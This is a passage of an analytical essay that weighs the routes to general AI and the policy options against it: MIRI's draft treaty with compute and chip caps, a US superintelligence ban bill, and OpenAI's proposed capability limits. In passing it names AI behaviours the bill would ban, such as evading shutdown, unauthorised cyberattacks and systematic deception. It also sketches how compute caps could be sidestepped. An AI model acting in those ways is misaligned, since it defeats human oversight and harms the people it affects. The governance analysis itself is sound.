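The AAAI panel found that current systems were bad at long-term planning and causal reasoning, could not learn continuously, and lacked a humanlike memory for events. Qureshi, Sapkota and colleagues (2025) argue in *Thinking Beyond Tokens* that these are faults of architecture, which neither more scale nor further training on top of text prediction can fix. But some of their own evidence suggests otherwise. They cite Tree of Thoughts, a procedure that has a model explore several lines of reasoning and go back when one fails. It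 raised GPT-4's success rate on a number puzzle from 4 percent to 74 percent without changing the network, so at least some of the model's planning failures came from how people used it.

Events since the survey have also weakened the point about planning. In July 2025, experimental LLMs from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal, and wrote their proofs in ordinary language. Claude Mythos Preview's 16-hour result came less than a year later. Developers got these results mostly by extending the existing approach, with more reinforcement learning and more computation when answering, which is evidence that the approach was not nearly exhausted in 2025.

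Progress in software and mathematics doesn't settle the survey question, because reinforcement learning should help most in subjects like these, where a program or an expert can check the answers. Models also still lack lasting learning, since their weights normally stay fixed while people use them. A model can keep notes, but it does not get better at a job over a year the way an employee does. Byrnes's test of founding and growing a large company without human help is harder still, and nobody has reported an AI that passed it.

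### The routes compared

LLMs are the only route with demonstrated competence across a wide range of subjects. Brain emulation has the strongest argument in principle, because a good enough copy of a person's brain would be generally intelligent, but its results so far go no further than the fly. The human brain shows that brain-like learning can produce general intelligence, but nobody has built a working system that learns this way. World models, learning from experience, and small recursive networks have all produced impressive narrow results, but the claim that any of them would become general without an LLM is so far supported only by argument.

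| Route | Main input | Best demonstrated result | Nearest obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMs with reinforcement learning | Human text, checkable problems, very large amounts of computation | Broad competence, including software tasks that take people 16 hours or more | Lasting learning after training, and work that is hard to check |
| Whole brain emulation | Scans and recordings of a brain | Complete fly connectome, with models that predict parts of its feeding and grooming circuits | Properties of neurons and synapses that the wiring does not show |
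| Brain-like learning | A theory of how the cortex learns | Toy simulations | No agreed theory |
| World models | Video, plus some robot data | Robot arms that place a cup correctly in 80% of attempts in new surroundings | Long plans and abstract subjects |
| Learning from experience | An environment with clear rewards | Superhuman chess learned without human games | Safe, fast practice and clear rewards outside games and mathematics |
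| Program search and small recursive networks | A few examples per puzzle, with hand-written operations or a small trained network | 45% on ARC-AGI-1 with 7 million parameters | Too many possible programs, and separate training for each kind of puzzle |

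## Whether the routes are independent of one another

General AI can look likely even if none of these routes does, because if several could work, it fails to arrive only if all of them fail. Vinge used this argument in 1993, when he called the number of possible means "another reason for having confidence" that superhuman intelligence would come. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the same point in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), writing that if one path is blocked, people can still make progress on the others. The argument depends on the assumption that the routes can fail separately.

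### The arithmetic of many routes

Suppose there are *n* routes and route *i* succeeds with probability *p_i*. If the routes are independent, meaning that the outcome on one tells us nothing about the outcome on another, then

P(at least one succeeds) = 1 − (1 − *p_1*)(1 − *p_2*)…(1 − *p_n*)

If four independent routes each have a 30 percent chance of success, the probability that all of them fail is 0.7^4, or 24 percent, so the probability that at least one succeeds is 76 percent. These numbers only illustrate the formula, since nobody knows the real chances.

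Now suppose that all four routes need the same condition, such as much cheaper computing power, and that this condition has an even chance of being met. Each route succeeds 60 percent of the time if the condition is met and always fails if it is not. Each route still has a 30 percent chance of success, but the chance that at least one succeeds is now 0.5 × (1 − 0.4^4), or 49 percent.

| Number of routes, each at 30% | Independent | All dependent on one condition |
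|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 51% | 42% |
| 4 | 76% | 49% |
| 10 | 97% | just under 50% |

With a shared condition, the total can never exceed the chance that the condition holds, however many routes people add.

Dependence also means that one route's result changes the chances of the others. If three independent routes have failed, the fourth still has a 30 percent chance. In the example with a shared condition, three failures make it much more likely that the condition doesn't hold, and the fourth route's chance drops to about 4 percent. A success proves that the condition holds, so the chance for each remaining route doubles to 60 percent.

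### What the routes share

Three of the four routes on Vinge's list relied on computers, and he saw that a single fact could rule out all three. Some researchers in 1992 suspected that one neuron computes far more than people generally believed. If they were right, he wrote, computer hardware might stop improving long before it matched the brain, and nothing would ever "wake up". The fourth route, improving human brains by biological means, would not have produced general intelligence in software.

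The six routes in the previous section also all use computers, but they need very different amounts of computation. Training Grok 4 took about 200,000 times as much computation as Byrnes guesses a brain-like learning algorithm would need. If chips stopped improving now, LLMs might stall short of general intelligence, while Byrnes's route, if he is right about it, would hardly be affected.

The routes overlap less in the data they need. LLMs need text, world models need video, and brain emulation needs scans and recordings of living tissue. A shortage of human writing, for example, would not slow research on brain emulation.

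Methods overlap much more. LLMs, world models, AlphaZero and the Tiny Recursive Model are all neural networks trained by backpropagation. If networks trained this way cannot learn something that general intelligence requires, all of these approaches will fail, and anyone who counted them as separate chances will have been too confident. Brain emulation might still work, because it copies a brain that has already done its learning. Researchers can also move fairly easily between the neural network approaches, which can spread mistaken beliefs as well as useful ideas.

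One route can also help another without reaching general intelligence itself. AI did most of the tracing for the fruit fly connectome, so better image recognition makes brain mapping cheaper. If LLMs and brain emulation each have an independent 30 percent chance of reaching general intelligence, the chance that at least one does is 51 percent. If tools from work on LLMs raise the chance for brain emulation to 40 percent, whether or not LLMs themselves ever become general, the total rises to 1 − (0.7 × 0.6), or 58 percent. Vinge expected AI and intelligence amplification, his term for using networks and interfaces to improve people's own thinking, to help each other in this way.

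### The hardware lottery

Success on one route can also leave the others short of money, people and suitable machines. Hooker's *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) describes how a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if other ideas are as good or better. Neural networks benefited from such luck. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) recounts that deep learning took off when researchers ran it on graphics chips, and that the image network AlexNet was the tipping point.

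Hooker warns that pursuing research outside the mainstream becomes harder as chips become more specialised. *Beyond Moore's Law* gives the current example of chip designers optimising for the transformers inside LLMs. Text diffusion models, which start from a rough or scrambled passage and repeatedly refine all of it, might turn out better in the long run but lack efficient hardware.

This makes the current ranking of the routes weaker evidence of what the alternatives could do, because LLMs are far ahead but have also had the most money and the best-suited chips. It also makes the alternatives worse backups. If LLMs stopped improving, another route might need new chips, new software and several years of training for the people who would use them. The argument from many routes is about whether general AI ever arrives, and such a delay would not change the answer, though it would matter a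 great deal to anyone planning for the next decade.

The hardware lottery has limits. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) points out that researchers can influence hardware as well as adapt to it. They can design methods for chips still in development, which gives manufacturers a market, or design the chip and the method together. Some rivals of LLMs, such as V-JEPA 2 and the Tiny Recursive Model, also run on existing chips.

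Competition for money affects the combined chance of success differently from a shared condition. Suppose a funder can afford only one of two routes and chooses by tossing a coin. The funded route has a 60 percent chance of success, and the other has none. Before the toss, each route has a 30 percent chance, yet the chance that one of them succeeds is 60 percent. It would be 51 percent if the routes were independent, because then both would sometimes succeed. The main danger of funding only one route is that funders choose one that cannot work and keep backing it.

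### Fewer solutions to harder problems

The routes would also depend on one another if general intelligence had very few workable designs. Two neuroscience papers offer a reason to expect this. Cao and Yamins (2021), in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, propose that the harder a task is, the fewer systems can do it, which they call the contravariance principle. They call task A harder than task B if every solution to A also solves B, which means that A cannot have more solutions than B.

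Cao and Yamins give the example of a network that has to tell two simple shapes apart on a grey background. Many designs can do this, but far fewer can sort photographs of the real world into a thousand kinds of object. Cao and Yamins expect those few to resemble one another, and the visual system of a monkey, in the ways that matter for the task. They compare this with fins, which evolved separately in several lines of swimming animals and look alike because they serve the same function.

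Cao and Yamins concede that the principle is a tautology, and they do not claim that any task has a unique solution. Making a task harder could cut the number of workable designs from 10^100 to 10^50 and still leave an enormous number. They also warn that a design may be the only one we see because of historical accident, even though others would have worked just as well. That caution applies to LLMs too, given the hardware lottery.

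The newer paper tries to turn the idea into mathematics. Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, compare two networks that solve the same task. Two layers are weakly aligned if a linear conversion (multiplying by fixed numbers, adding up and shifting) turns the activity of one into the activity of the other. They are strongly aligned if individual units match, apart from a change of scale. Suppose that a layer has *d* units and that the task cannot be solved with fewer than *m* of them doing real nonlinear work. If the networks are weakly aligned at that layer and the next, then under the theorem's conditions

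share of units that match ≥ *m*/*d*

If a layer has 1,000 units and the task needs at least 800, at least 80 percent of the units match. Another theorem covers minimal networks, which have no redundant units. If two such networks are weakly aligned at their final layer, their earlier layers match too, except in cases that almost never occur among randomly chosen weights.

Yamins and Nayebi conclude that convergence between artificial networks and brains is probably inevitable for minimal solutions to hard enough tasks. They say that two of their assumptions still need testing: that real networks and brains are minimal, and that learning does not steer networks into the exceptional cases. Minimality looks doubtful for LLMs, since developers usually give them plenty of spare capacity. The theorems also compare layered networks only with each other, so they don't apply to a program search, for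 instance.

### Do different networks represent the world alike?

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) make a broader claim from measurements in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. A network turns an input, such as a picture, into a list of numbers called a representation. They argue that as networks improve, their representations converge toward one shared statistical model of reality, which they name after Plato's idea of a reality behind appearances.

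Among 78 vision models with different designs and training data, those that did well on more tasks also represented pictures more alike. The bolder test compared vision models with language models:

1. Take 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions.
2. Give the pictures to the vision model and the captions to the language model.
3. For each picture, find the ten others that the vision model represents most similarly. Do the same for its caption in the language model.
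4. Work out what share of the ten neighbours the two lists have in common, and average it over all the pairs.

Better language models agreed more with vision models, although neither kind had to learn from the other's data. But the agreement score reached only 0.16 out of 1, which means the models shared an average of 1.6 nearest neighbours out of ten, compared with about 0.1 out of ten by chance. Huh and colleagues leave open whether 0.16 means strong agreement with some noise or poor agreement with a lot left to explain.

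They suggest three causes. The more tasks a network has to do, the fewer representations will work for all of them, which is Cao and Yamins's principle again. Larger networks are more likely to be able to learn the best representation. Training also favours simple solutions, perhaps more strongly in larger networks.

Much of the later criticism concerns measurement. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that large models can score as similar merely because they are large. Some similarity scores rise with the length of the lists of numbers that models use to represent their inputs, even when the data are unrelated. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Deeper models are therefore more likely to match by chance, since two 40-layer models have 1,600 pairs of layers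 to compare and two 12-layer models have only 144.

To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to the pictures, and repeated the whole comparison many times. This gave a cutoff that unrelated data would exceed only about 5 percent of the time. They then rescaled each score:

corrected score = (observed score − cutoff) / (1 − cutoff)

For example, an observed score of 0.40 with a cutoff of 0.30 becomes 0.14, and any score below the cutoff becomes zero. After this adjustment, the correlation between language ability and one common measure of overall similarity fell from 0.86 to 0.45 over 204 pairs of models, while the correlation for the nearest-neighbour measure stayed near 0.85. So models increasingly agree about which things are close together, but not about how far apart they are. Gröger and colleagues see this as refining the hypothesis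 rather than refuting it.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the agreement extends beyond close neighbours. For each model, the researchers found the shortest set of links that joins all the samples into one network, then counted the links that two models shared. The overlap generally grew with the models' capacity, even after the correction. When they also required the links to have similar lengths, the agreement weakened and the trend flattened.

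Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) report a more damaging result in *Back into Plato's Cave*, where they enlarged the collection from which each item's nearest neighbours are drawn. In a small collection, two models may give an item the same neighbour because no better match is available. With millions of items, a vision model can match a car to another in the same pose, while a language model matches its caption to one about the same make. The score for a typical pair of vision and language models fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million. That is still far above chance, but pairs of vision models and pairs of language models kept scores between 0.35 and 0.62.

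Koepke and colleagues also tested 55 language models. On tests of reasoning and knowledge, the newer models did not continue the rising trend of 2024, but they partly did on two older language benchmarks. Longer captions helped only up to 100 to 250 words, so missing detail in the text was not the whole explanation. The researchers conclude that vision and language models share broad categories but arrange the details differently.

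Researchers still disagree about how much this evidence shows. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "already overwhelming", but acknowledges that there is no consensus on what the models are converging to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects to inferring a single underlying reality from similar representations, and suggests that some of the measured similarity may be spurious. The corrected nearest-neighbour results make the agreement hard to dismiss entirely, but in Koepke's larger collections it is limited to coarse structure.

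It is also hard to judge from these tests whether the routes are independent, because nearly all the models are neural networks that learned from pictures and text made by people, a small corner of the possible designs. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) notes that the hypothesis remains largely unexplored for models that predict the effects of actions. Huh and colleagues themselves say that the hardware lottery and researchers' wish to imitate human thinking may contribute to the convergence. If so, the systems resemble one another because people built them from the same ingredients, and the resemblance is not evidence that other designs would fail.

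Brains provide a better comparison because they evolved without the hardware and training data that AI systems use. Yamins and Nayebi summarise fifteen years of studies in which networks that did better at seeing or hearing also predicted recorded brain activity better. This is good evidence that some perceptual problems have a limited range of solutions. But planning a project or learning a new profession is very different from perception, and nobody has comparable measurements for such tasks.

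### Kelly's many kinds of mind

Unlike Huh and colleagues, who expect convergence, the technology writer Kevin Kelly expects variety. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, published in The Technium, he argues that intelligence has many dimensions and that animals cannot be ranked on a single scale. A squirrel can remember where it put several thousand acorns, which no human could do. Kelly sees human intelligence as one very specific kind that evolved for survival on this planet. He expects engineers to build other kinds, much as they built aircraft with fixed wings and propellers instead of flapping wings.

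Kelly gives two reasons why the routes should lead to different kinds of mind. One is that every design involves trade-offs, so a mind that does everything cannot do each thing as well as a specialist. The other is that the material a mind is made of affects how it thinks. Any computer can in principle carry out any computation, but only with unlimited time and memory. In practice a mind has to respond in time, and Kelly thinks that only something very like living brain tissue will think very much as people do.

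Newer systems have weakened the trade-off argument in one respect. Huh and colleagues point out that developers used to build separate systems for dialogue, for parsing sentences and for detecting the mood of a text, and that a single LLM now handles all of them. Specialized systems can still do better on particular tasks, but general intelligence as defined here requires good performance across the range of tasks, not the best performance on each one. Kelly's own example of flight counts against treating the material as a barrier, since aircraft can cross oceans without flying the way birds do.

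Kelly is more persuasive about what the different systems would be like. Two systems could both meet the definition of general intelligence yet have very different strengths, weaknesses and ways of failing. An emulated person would presumably keep that person's memories and habits, while a system that learned from its own experiments might have no such memories or habits. Koepke and colleagues' results fit this on a small scale, since their models matched on what a picture showed but differed on what it most resembled.

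### One route, one destination, one bottleneck

The claim that there is only one route to general AI might mean that only one method works, that every method produces much the same kind of system, or that every method needs the same scarce input. Any of these could be true without the others. The builders of the first atomic bombs had two routes, enriched uranium and plutonium, but both started from uranium, so a lack of uranium ore would have stopped both.

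The evidence about representations mainly concerns where the routes lead. Huh and colleagues expect large enough models to converge whatever their architecture, though some methods would need far more computation than others. If they are right, the case for several routes is stronger. Bostrom made a related point in 2014, that different paths can lead to the same destination. If Kelly is right, some routes may end in systems that are brilliant at some things and helpless at others. Those would not count as successes in the formula, so its total would fall.

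A bottleneck most directly undermines the argument from many routes, because it corresponds to the shared condition in the worked example. Fast chips are the most obvious candidate, but an input that every route uses is a bottleneck only for the routes that need more of it than they can get.

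## What happens when one route is restricted

A rule against general AI has to target something specific, such as a training method or a kind of chip. According to the displacement objection, developers will then switch to whatever the rule leaves out, so the rule will burden the public without preventing general AI. That is right only if another route exists, developers can follow it with the resources they still have, and it leads to general AI soon enough to make the rule pointless.

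Vinge raised a different objection in 1993. He thought that every advance in automation brings such a large commercial or military advantage that a law against it only ensures somebody else gets it first. The work moves to another country or company, but the method stays the same. A worldwide ban on LLMs would address this objection, but developers could still switch to another method. A ban on every method in a single country would prevent that switch there, but the work could still move abroad.

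Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, give rough figures for Vinge's problem. If the United States stopped alone, they expect the nearest Chinese company to catch up in about six months. If China stopped too but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, they think the next developer would probably need a couple of years. Both estimates are for reaching the current frontier, and nobody knows how much longer superintelligence would take.

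### Methods, inputs, intentions and results

A rule on methods might ban training neural networks above a certain size by backpropagation. This kind of rule most easily shifts work to other methods, because a developer can comply by changing technique. Scher and colleagues worry that a treaty against machine learning alone would encourage researchers to invent methods just outside its definitions.

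A rule on inputs limits something developers need, such as chips, electricity or buildings. *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026) summarises one example, a US bill for a moratorium on AI data centres. Such a rule covers every route that needs a lot of the input, and inspectors can count chips more easily than they can judge an algorithm. But it also restricts harmless uses of the input and misses any route that needs little of it.

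A rule based on intent would forbid research aimed at general AI, including research that uses techniques nobody has invented yet. But a prosecutor would have to show what the developer intended, and the same experiment may lead to both a better translation program and general AI.

A rule on results would forbid systems that can do certain things. It would also apply to every technique, and it comes closest to addressing what legislators fear. But enforcing it requires someone to measure what a system can do, usually after the system has been built.

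### A draft treaty with numbers in it

Scher and his co-authors at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) think developers are not on course to make superintelligence safe, so they drafted a treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to prevent anyone from building it, possibly for decades. They define superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, but they want to stop progress earlier, before general AI can automate AI research. They admit that governments are not yet willing to sign the treaty.

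The draft combines all four kinds of rule, but it depends most on these limits:

- Nobody may train a model with more than 10^24 FLOP.
- A training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors, and it may use only techniques on an approved list.
- Nobody may spend more than 10^23 FLOP on further training of a model that existed before the treaty.
- Nobody may keep AI chips with more computing capacity or memory than 16 H100s outside a declared and monitored site. (The H100 is an Nvidia chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.)

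The ban level is low by current standards. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and Grok 4 took about 500 times as much as the draft would allow. Scher and colleagues set the level low because nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous. They would rather limit abilities than computation, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, and research on emergent abilities has not solved that problem.

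The approved list makes displacement harder. Most rules on methods forbid particular techniques, so a developer can avoid them by inventing one the drafters didn't foresee. Under the list, a new technique is illegal in a monitored run until officials approve it. The draft also presumes that anyone who breaks the limits without permission was aiming at superintelligence, so inspectors don't have to prove intent. However, the list does not apply to training runs below 10^22 FLOP, which need no approval.

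### What sixteen chips can do

An H100 performs 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and about twice as many on 8-bit numbers. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so Scher and colleagues assume that they run at half their full speed. Sixteen of them, working with 8-bit numbers, then perform

16 × (1.98 × 10^15) × 0.5 = 1.6 × 10^16 FLOPS

At that speed, somebody with unmonitored chips could reach the lower threshold of 10^22 FLOP in about 7.3 days and the ban level of 10^24 FLOP in about two years. With 16-bit numbers, both would take twice as long.

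A violator might try to link several small clusters. Ten of them could reach 10^24 FLOP in 73 days if sending data between them took no time. To prevent this, the draft counts linked chips as one cluster when they work together or when the connections between them are fast. Enforcing this rule still depends on finding the chips. Scher and colleagues think that inspectors could easily find a data centre with 100,000 chips and could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and they expect the search to become quite difficult below 100.

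### Which routes the treaty would cover

Article VIII, the part of the draft on research, deals most directly with other routes. It restricts work in machine learning and in "other artificial intelligence paradigms" if the work would bring superintelligence materially closer or make the treaty harder to verify. It lists four kinds of restricted research:

- better ways to train general-purpose AI, if they would greatly increase its abilities or greatly reduce the computation it needs;
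- ways to train outside monitored sites or to evade the thresholds;
- better manufacturing of AI chips;
- better design of AI chips.

Officials would classify each restricted activity as either prohibited or controlled, and controlled activities could continue under monitoring. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would stay unrestricted unless it advanced general cognitive abilities.

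The commentary on Article VIII names connectomics, brain-inspired AI, fast genetic algorithms and "GOFAI", an older style of AI that reasons with explicit symbols. These include several of the main alternatives to LLMs. But Scher and colleagues only want to keep the option of restricting these fields, in case one looks likely to lead to superintelligence.

The treaty's technical body could extend the restrictions without a new treaty. In an emergency, its director could immediately change the boundaries of restricted research for thirty days. After that, an Executive Council would have to approve the change. The Council's first members would be the United States and China, and either could veto it. If either government thought it was ahead on a new route, it could therefore keep that route open.

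The exemption for applications might leave another gap. A laboratory that maps a mouse brain to study dementia is doing medical research, but the same map would be useful for an emulation. Officials would have to decide when such work begins to advance general abilities, and by then the map might already be public.

If the response under Article VIII were slow, the numerical limits would have to stop a developer from switching routes. Estimates from earlier sections show roughly how well the limits would work.

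| Route | What it needs | Whether the numerical limits stop it |
|---|---|---|
| LLMs at the scale of Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 FLOP | Yes, by a factor of 500 |
| Repeating evolution | 10^41 FLOP on Cotra's estimate | Yes |
| Emulating a human brain | Roughly 4,500 to 9,000 chips to run it | Outside monitored sites, yes |
| Emulating a mouse brain | 1 to 2 terabytes of chip memory | Borderline, since the limit is 1.28 terabytes |
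| Networks of existing models | No new training | No, because people may go on running old models |
| Tiny recursive networks | At most 10^21 FLOP, on four chips | No |
| Brain-like learning, on Byrnes's guess | 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP, on one gaming chip | No |

The treaty's limits on chips and computation would block more routes than the displacement objection suggests. A developer who could no longer train large LLMs could not switch to simulated evolution or secretly run a human brain emulation, because both need far more hardware than the treaty would leave unmonitored. A mouse emulation and the tiny recursive networks would escape the limits, or nearly escape them, but neither would be general AI.

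If Byrnes's guess is right, his route would be the most serious gap, because the total computation it needs is only a quarter of the threshold at which monitoring begins. Scher and colleagues concede that methods other than deep learning would probably need much less computation, and that their treaty would fail if one of them succeeded. A limit on computation also gives developers a reason to look for methods that need little of it, which inspectors would find hardest to detect. The limit could therefore make the remaining routes more dangerous, but only if it led developers to get them working.

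Networks of existing models are a gap for a different reason. The draft mainly restricts training, and Scher and colleagues say it is much easier to verify that nobody is creating a new model than that an old one is not doing dangerous work. They considered this gap acceptable because the models of August 2025 did not seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence. Newer models can complete much longer tasks, so that argument is now weaker.

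### How better methods wear down a cap

A cap on computation is meant to limit ability, but as methods improve, the same ability takes less computation. LawAI, a legal research institute, warned in comments on a draft report for California that better algorithms and hardware may make thresholds based on training computation obsolete. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year.

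The effect is easy to calculate. If a past model used *g* times the permitted computation, and the computation needed falls by a factor of *r* each year, developers can match that model under the cap after

years = ln *g* / ln *r*

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train according to outside estimates, or 20 times the draft's ban level. If the compute needed to match it falls by a factor of three each year, that multiple drops to 6.7 after one year, 2.2 after two and 0.7 after three, so a legal run could match GPT-4 after about 2.7 years. Only the factor of three in the table comes from Scher and colleagues. The other rates show how much the result depends on that factor.

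| Yearly fall in computation needed | Matching DeepSeek-V3 (3 times the cap) | Matching GPT-4 (20 times) | Matching Grok 4 (500 times) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor of 1.2 | 6.0 years | 16 years | 34 years |
| Factor of 3 | 1.0 year | 2.7 years | 5.7 years |
| Factor of 6 | 0.6 years | 1.7 years | 3.5 years |
| Factor of 60 | 0.3 years | 0.7 years | 1.5 years |

Estimates of how fast methods improve can differ widely because they measure different things. Better training data may make a model more capable with the same amount of computation, and some researchers would count this as progress in methods and others would not. An average over many years also doesn't show sudden jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone reduced the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to almost two years of progress at the average rate.

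Matching an ability that a larger model already has is easier than reaching it for the first time, because a small model can learn from the larger one's output. The treaty would leave old models in use, so developers could still train small models this way, but that would not directly show anyone how to go beyond the old models. If no existing model is general, very fast progress at catching up is therefore weak evidence of how soon someone could build general AI under the cap.

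The limit on chips also becomes less protective over time. If training became three times as efficient each year, the limit would have to fall from 16 chips to about 5 after one year, fewer than 2 after two years, and less than one after three years to give the same protection. If the limit stayed at 16, then after three years unmonitored chips could complete the equivalent of today's 10^24 FLOP run in 27 days instead of two years. Scher and colleagues expect that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous if the trend continued, and they do not want governments to monitor those.

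### Whether better methods need large computers

A cap on training might slow the discovery of methods that would make the cap ineffective, because researchers find better methods partly by experiment, and those experiments may need large training runs. If small runs are enough, research can continue under the cap until methods improve so much that the cap no longer matters.

Wei and colleagues' list of emergent abilities includes one technique that helps small models and another that helps only much larger ones. Extra training on intermediate steps began to help with 8-digit addition at less than a hundredth of the training compute at which the treaty's monitoring begins. Prompting a model to write out its steps began to help with word problems only at about an eighth of the ban level. A researcher who tried that prompt on small models would have found no benefit and might have dropped the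 idea.

Some improvements are visible at small scale, while others appear only in large models. A cap would mainly block discoveries that need new large models, and researchers could still try prompts on existing ones. The Tiny Recursive Model is another improvement that needed little hardware, but it applies only to puzzles.

An improvement that halves the computation a small model needs may save much more, or nothing, for a large one. If the biggest savings come only at large scale, the yearly factor of three may overstate how quickly developers could progress under a cap that keeps them at small scale. But people learn much more efficiently than current models do, and Scher and colleagues take this as evidence that much better algorithms exist. Nobody knows whether finding them requires large computers or only a good idea.

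This is why the draft restricts research as well as chips. A successful research ban would move the world from the table's row for a factor of three toward the row for 1.2. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people can contribute to frontier research. They propose to monitor them through interviews, auditors and rewards for informants, and they think most researchers would obey a law because they want ordinary careers.

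That seems plausible for research that needs a salary, a publisher and a data centre, but less so for an idea that one person can test at home. The United States classed strong encryption as a munition and controlled its export until 1996, yet the software still got abroad. Research restrictions could slow the flow of new methods without stopping it, and would also affect useful research in the same field.

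### Laws against what a system can do

Lawmakers could avoid some of these problems by banning abilities. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar propose a US law of this kind in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. According to their summary, the ban would cover any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that people could easily modify to do so. It would also cover any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

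This definition would include general AI as well as superintelligence, since a system that only matches people would be illegal. But two news reports, The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* and HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年*, say that a system would have to surpass people in most fields to be banned. The difference could decide whether the law applies to a machine that does most jobs about as well as a competent person.

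The proposal also limits computation. The Standard reports that developers could not train or modify systems above 10^25 FLOP until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had made its safety rules. The head of the department would adjust the limit every year. If methods became three times as efficient each year, the limit would have to fall to about 4 × 10^23 FLOP after three years to restrict the same abilities.

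The bills were still in committee in November 2026. HK01 reports that the Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November and that Representative Yassamin Ansari, a sponsor, then called for a pause on advanced AI on the first day of the new session. The sponsors would have to reintroduce the bills in that session. The Trump administration opposes mandatory licensing of new models.

A rule on results needs a test, and some campaigners would define the forbidden AI as whatever could lead to human extinction. In *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)*, an essay on LessWrong, a lawyer objects that a court could confirm this only after the extinction, when no court would be left. Vague terms are workable in ordinary criminal law because society survives a wrong verdict. The essay therefore recommends banning warning signs that officials can observe earlier, such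 as a system's ability to copy itself or to deceive people systematically.

The US bill partly follows this approach. HK01 says the bill would also ban systems with dangerous precursor abilities, including evading shutdown, carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks and recursively improving themselves. These rules would apply equally to a brain emulation, a brain-like algorithm or an LLM, so a developer could not evade them by changing routes.

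But officials can usually test for these abilities only after somebody has built the system, and a test with the wrong prompt may miss them. The lawyer's model is nuclear arms control, which uses clear lines such as 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of highly enriched uranium. These are limits on inputs, so inspectors can apply them before anyone has a bomb, and they cover both routes used to build the first atomic bombs. The nearest equivalent in AI is a limit on chips or computation, which the essay dismisses as a blunt measure that company lawyers will get around. The criticism is fair, mainly because the computation needed keeps falling, while the plutonium needed for a bomb changes far less. But it doesn't show that a test of abilities could replace a limit on inputs.

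AI companies have begun to propose limits based on results too. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, OpenAI argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026) reports that the first threshold would focus on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. The company suggests measuring capability by perplexity and other tests.

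Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower values mean better predictions. It is *e* raised to the power of the average cross-entropy loss, so a loss of 0.69 nats gives a perplexity of 2. The model is then as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants the standards to cover different technical approaches. Perplexity is poorly suited to that because it works for systems that assign probabilities to text, which a robot's world model or an emulated brain may never do. The company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also acknowledges that perplexity misses gains from step-by-step reasoning and that scores are hard to compare between laboratories. Under a limit based mainly on perplexity, even LLM developers could therefore shift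 their work to what the limit doesn't cover, by keeping the same base model and improving its reasoning. The proposal also leaves open who would enforce the limits.

### Systems that nobody meant to build

A ban on research aimed at general AI would not cover research that produces it by accident. Scher and colleagues also want their proposed treaty to prevent accidental superintelligence, so it would forbid activities that bring superintelligence materially closer, whatever their purpose. Its cap on training would apply even to a company that only wanted a better chatbot.

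This covers accidents that happen during a large training run. It offers less protection against the least planned case, in which many limited agents form a network that becomes general. Each company might be running an approved model on monitored chips without knowing what the whole network could do. To discover that ability, inspectors would have to decide which agents belonged to the network and then test them together.

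A law on results could in principle make such a network illegal, but it would still have to specify who was responsible. According to The Standard, the US bill would punish individuals who recklessly breach certain provisions. Recklessness normally means ignoring a known risk, so it might not apply to someone who contributed one harmless-looking agent. The lawyer's essay argues instead for strict liability, which holds developers responsible even without knowledge or intent. That would give companies a stronger reason to look for unexpected abilities, but it would not prevent an ability nobody could have foreseen, and it could punish people who took every reasonable precaution.

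### The value of delay

A restriction that only delays general AI may still be worth having if it gives people time to make AI safer. Suppose LLMs would reach general intelligence in 5 years and the next-fastest route would take 15. A complete ban on the LLM route would then delay general AI by 10 years. But if the people and money it displaced doubled the speed of work on the other route, general AI would arrive in 7.5 years, a delay of only 2.5 years.

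Nobody knows the real numbers, but the example shows that a partial ban would have a large benefit if the next route is far behind and hard to speed up. Current evidence suggests that it is, since no alternative has shown broad competence and some would need new chips or new kinds of data. A ban on better LLMs would also deprive researchers on other routes of some help, such as better AI tools. But the benefit could be almost nothing if somebody were already close to a brain-like algorithm, which would be hard for outsiders to know.

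Scher and colleagues think a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially but might not be long enough to solve the safety problems. A delay also postpones useful medicines and other benefits, and it could give a secret project time to catch up. Its value therefore depends on how long it lasts and what people do with the time.

### Technologies that people held back

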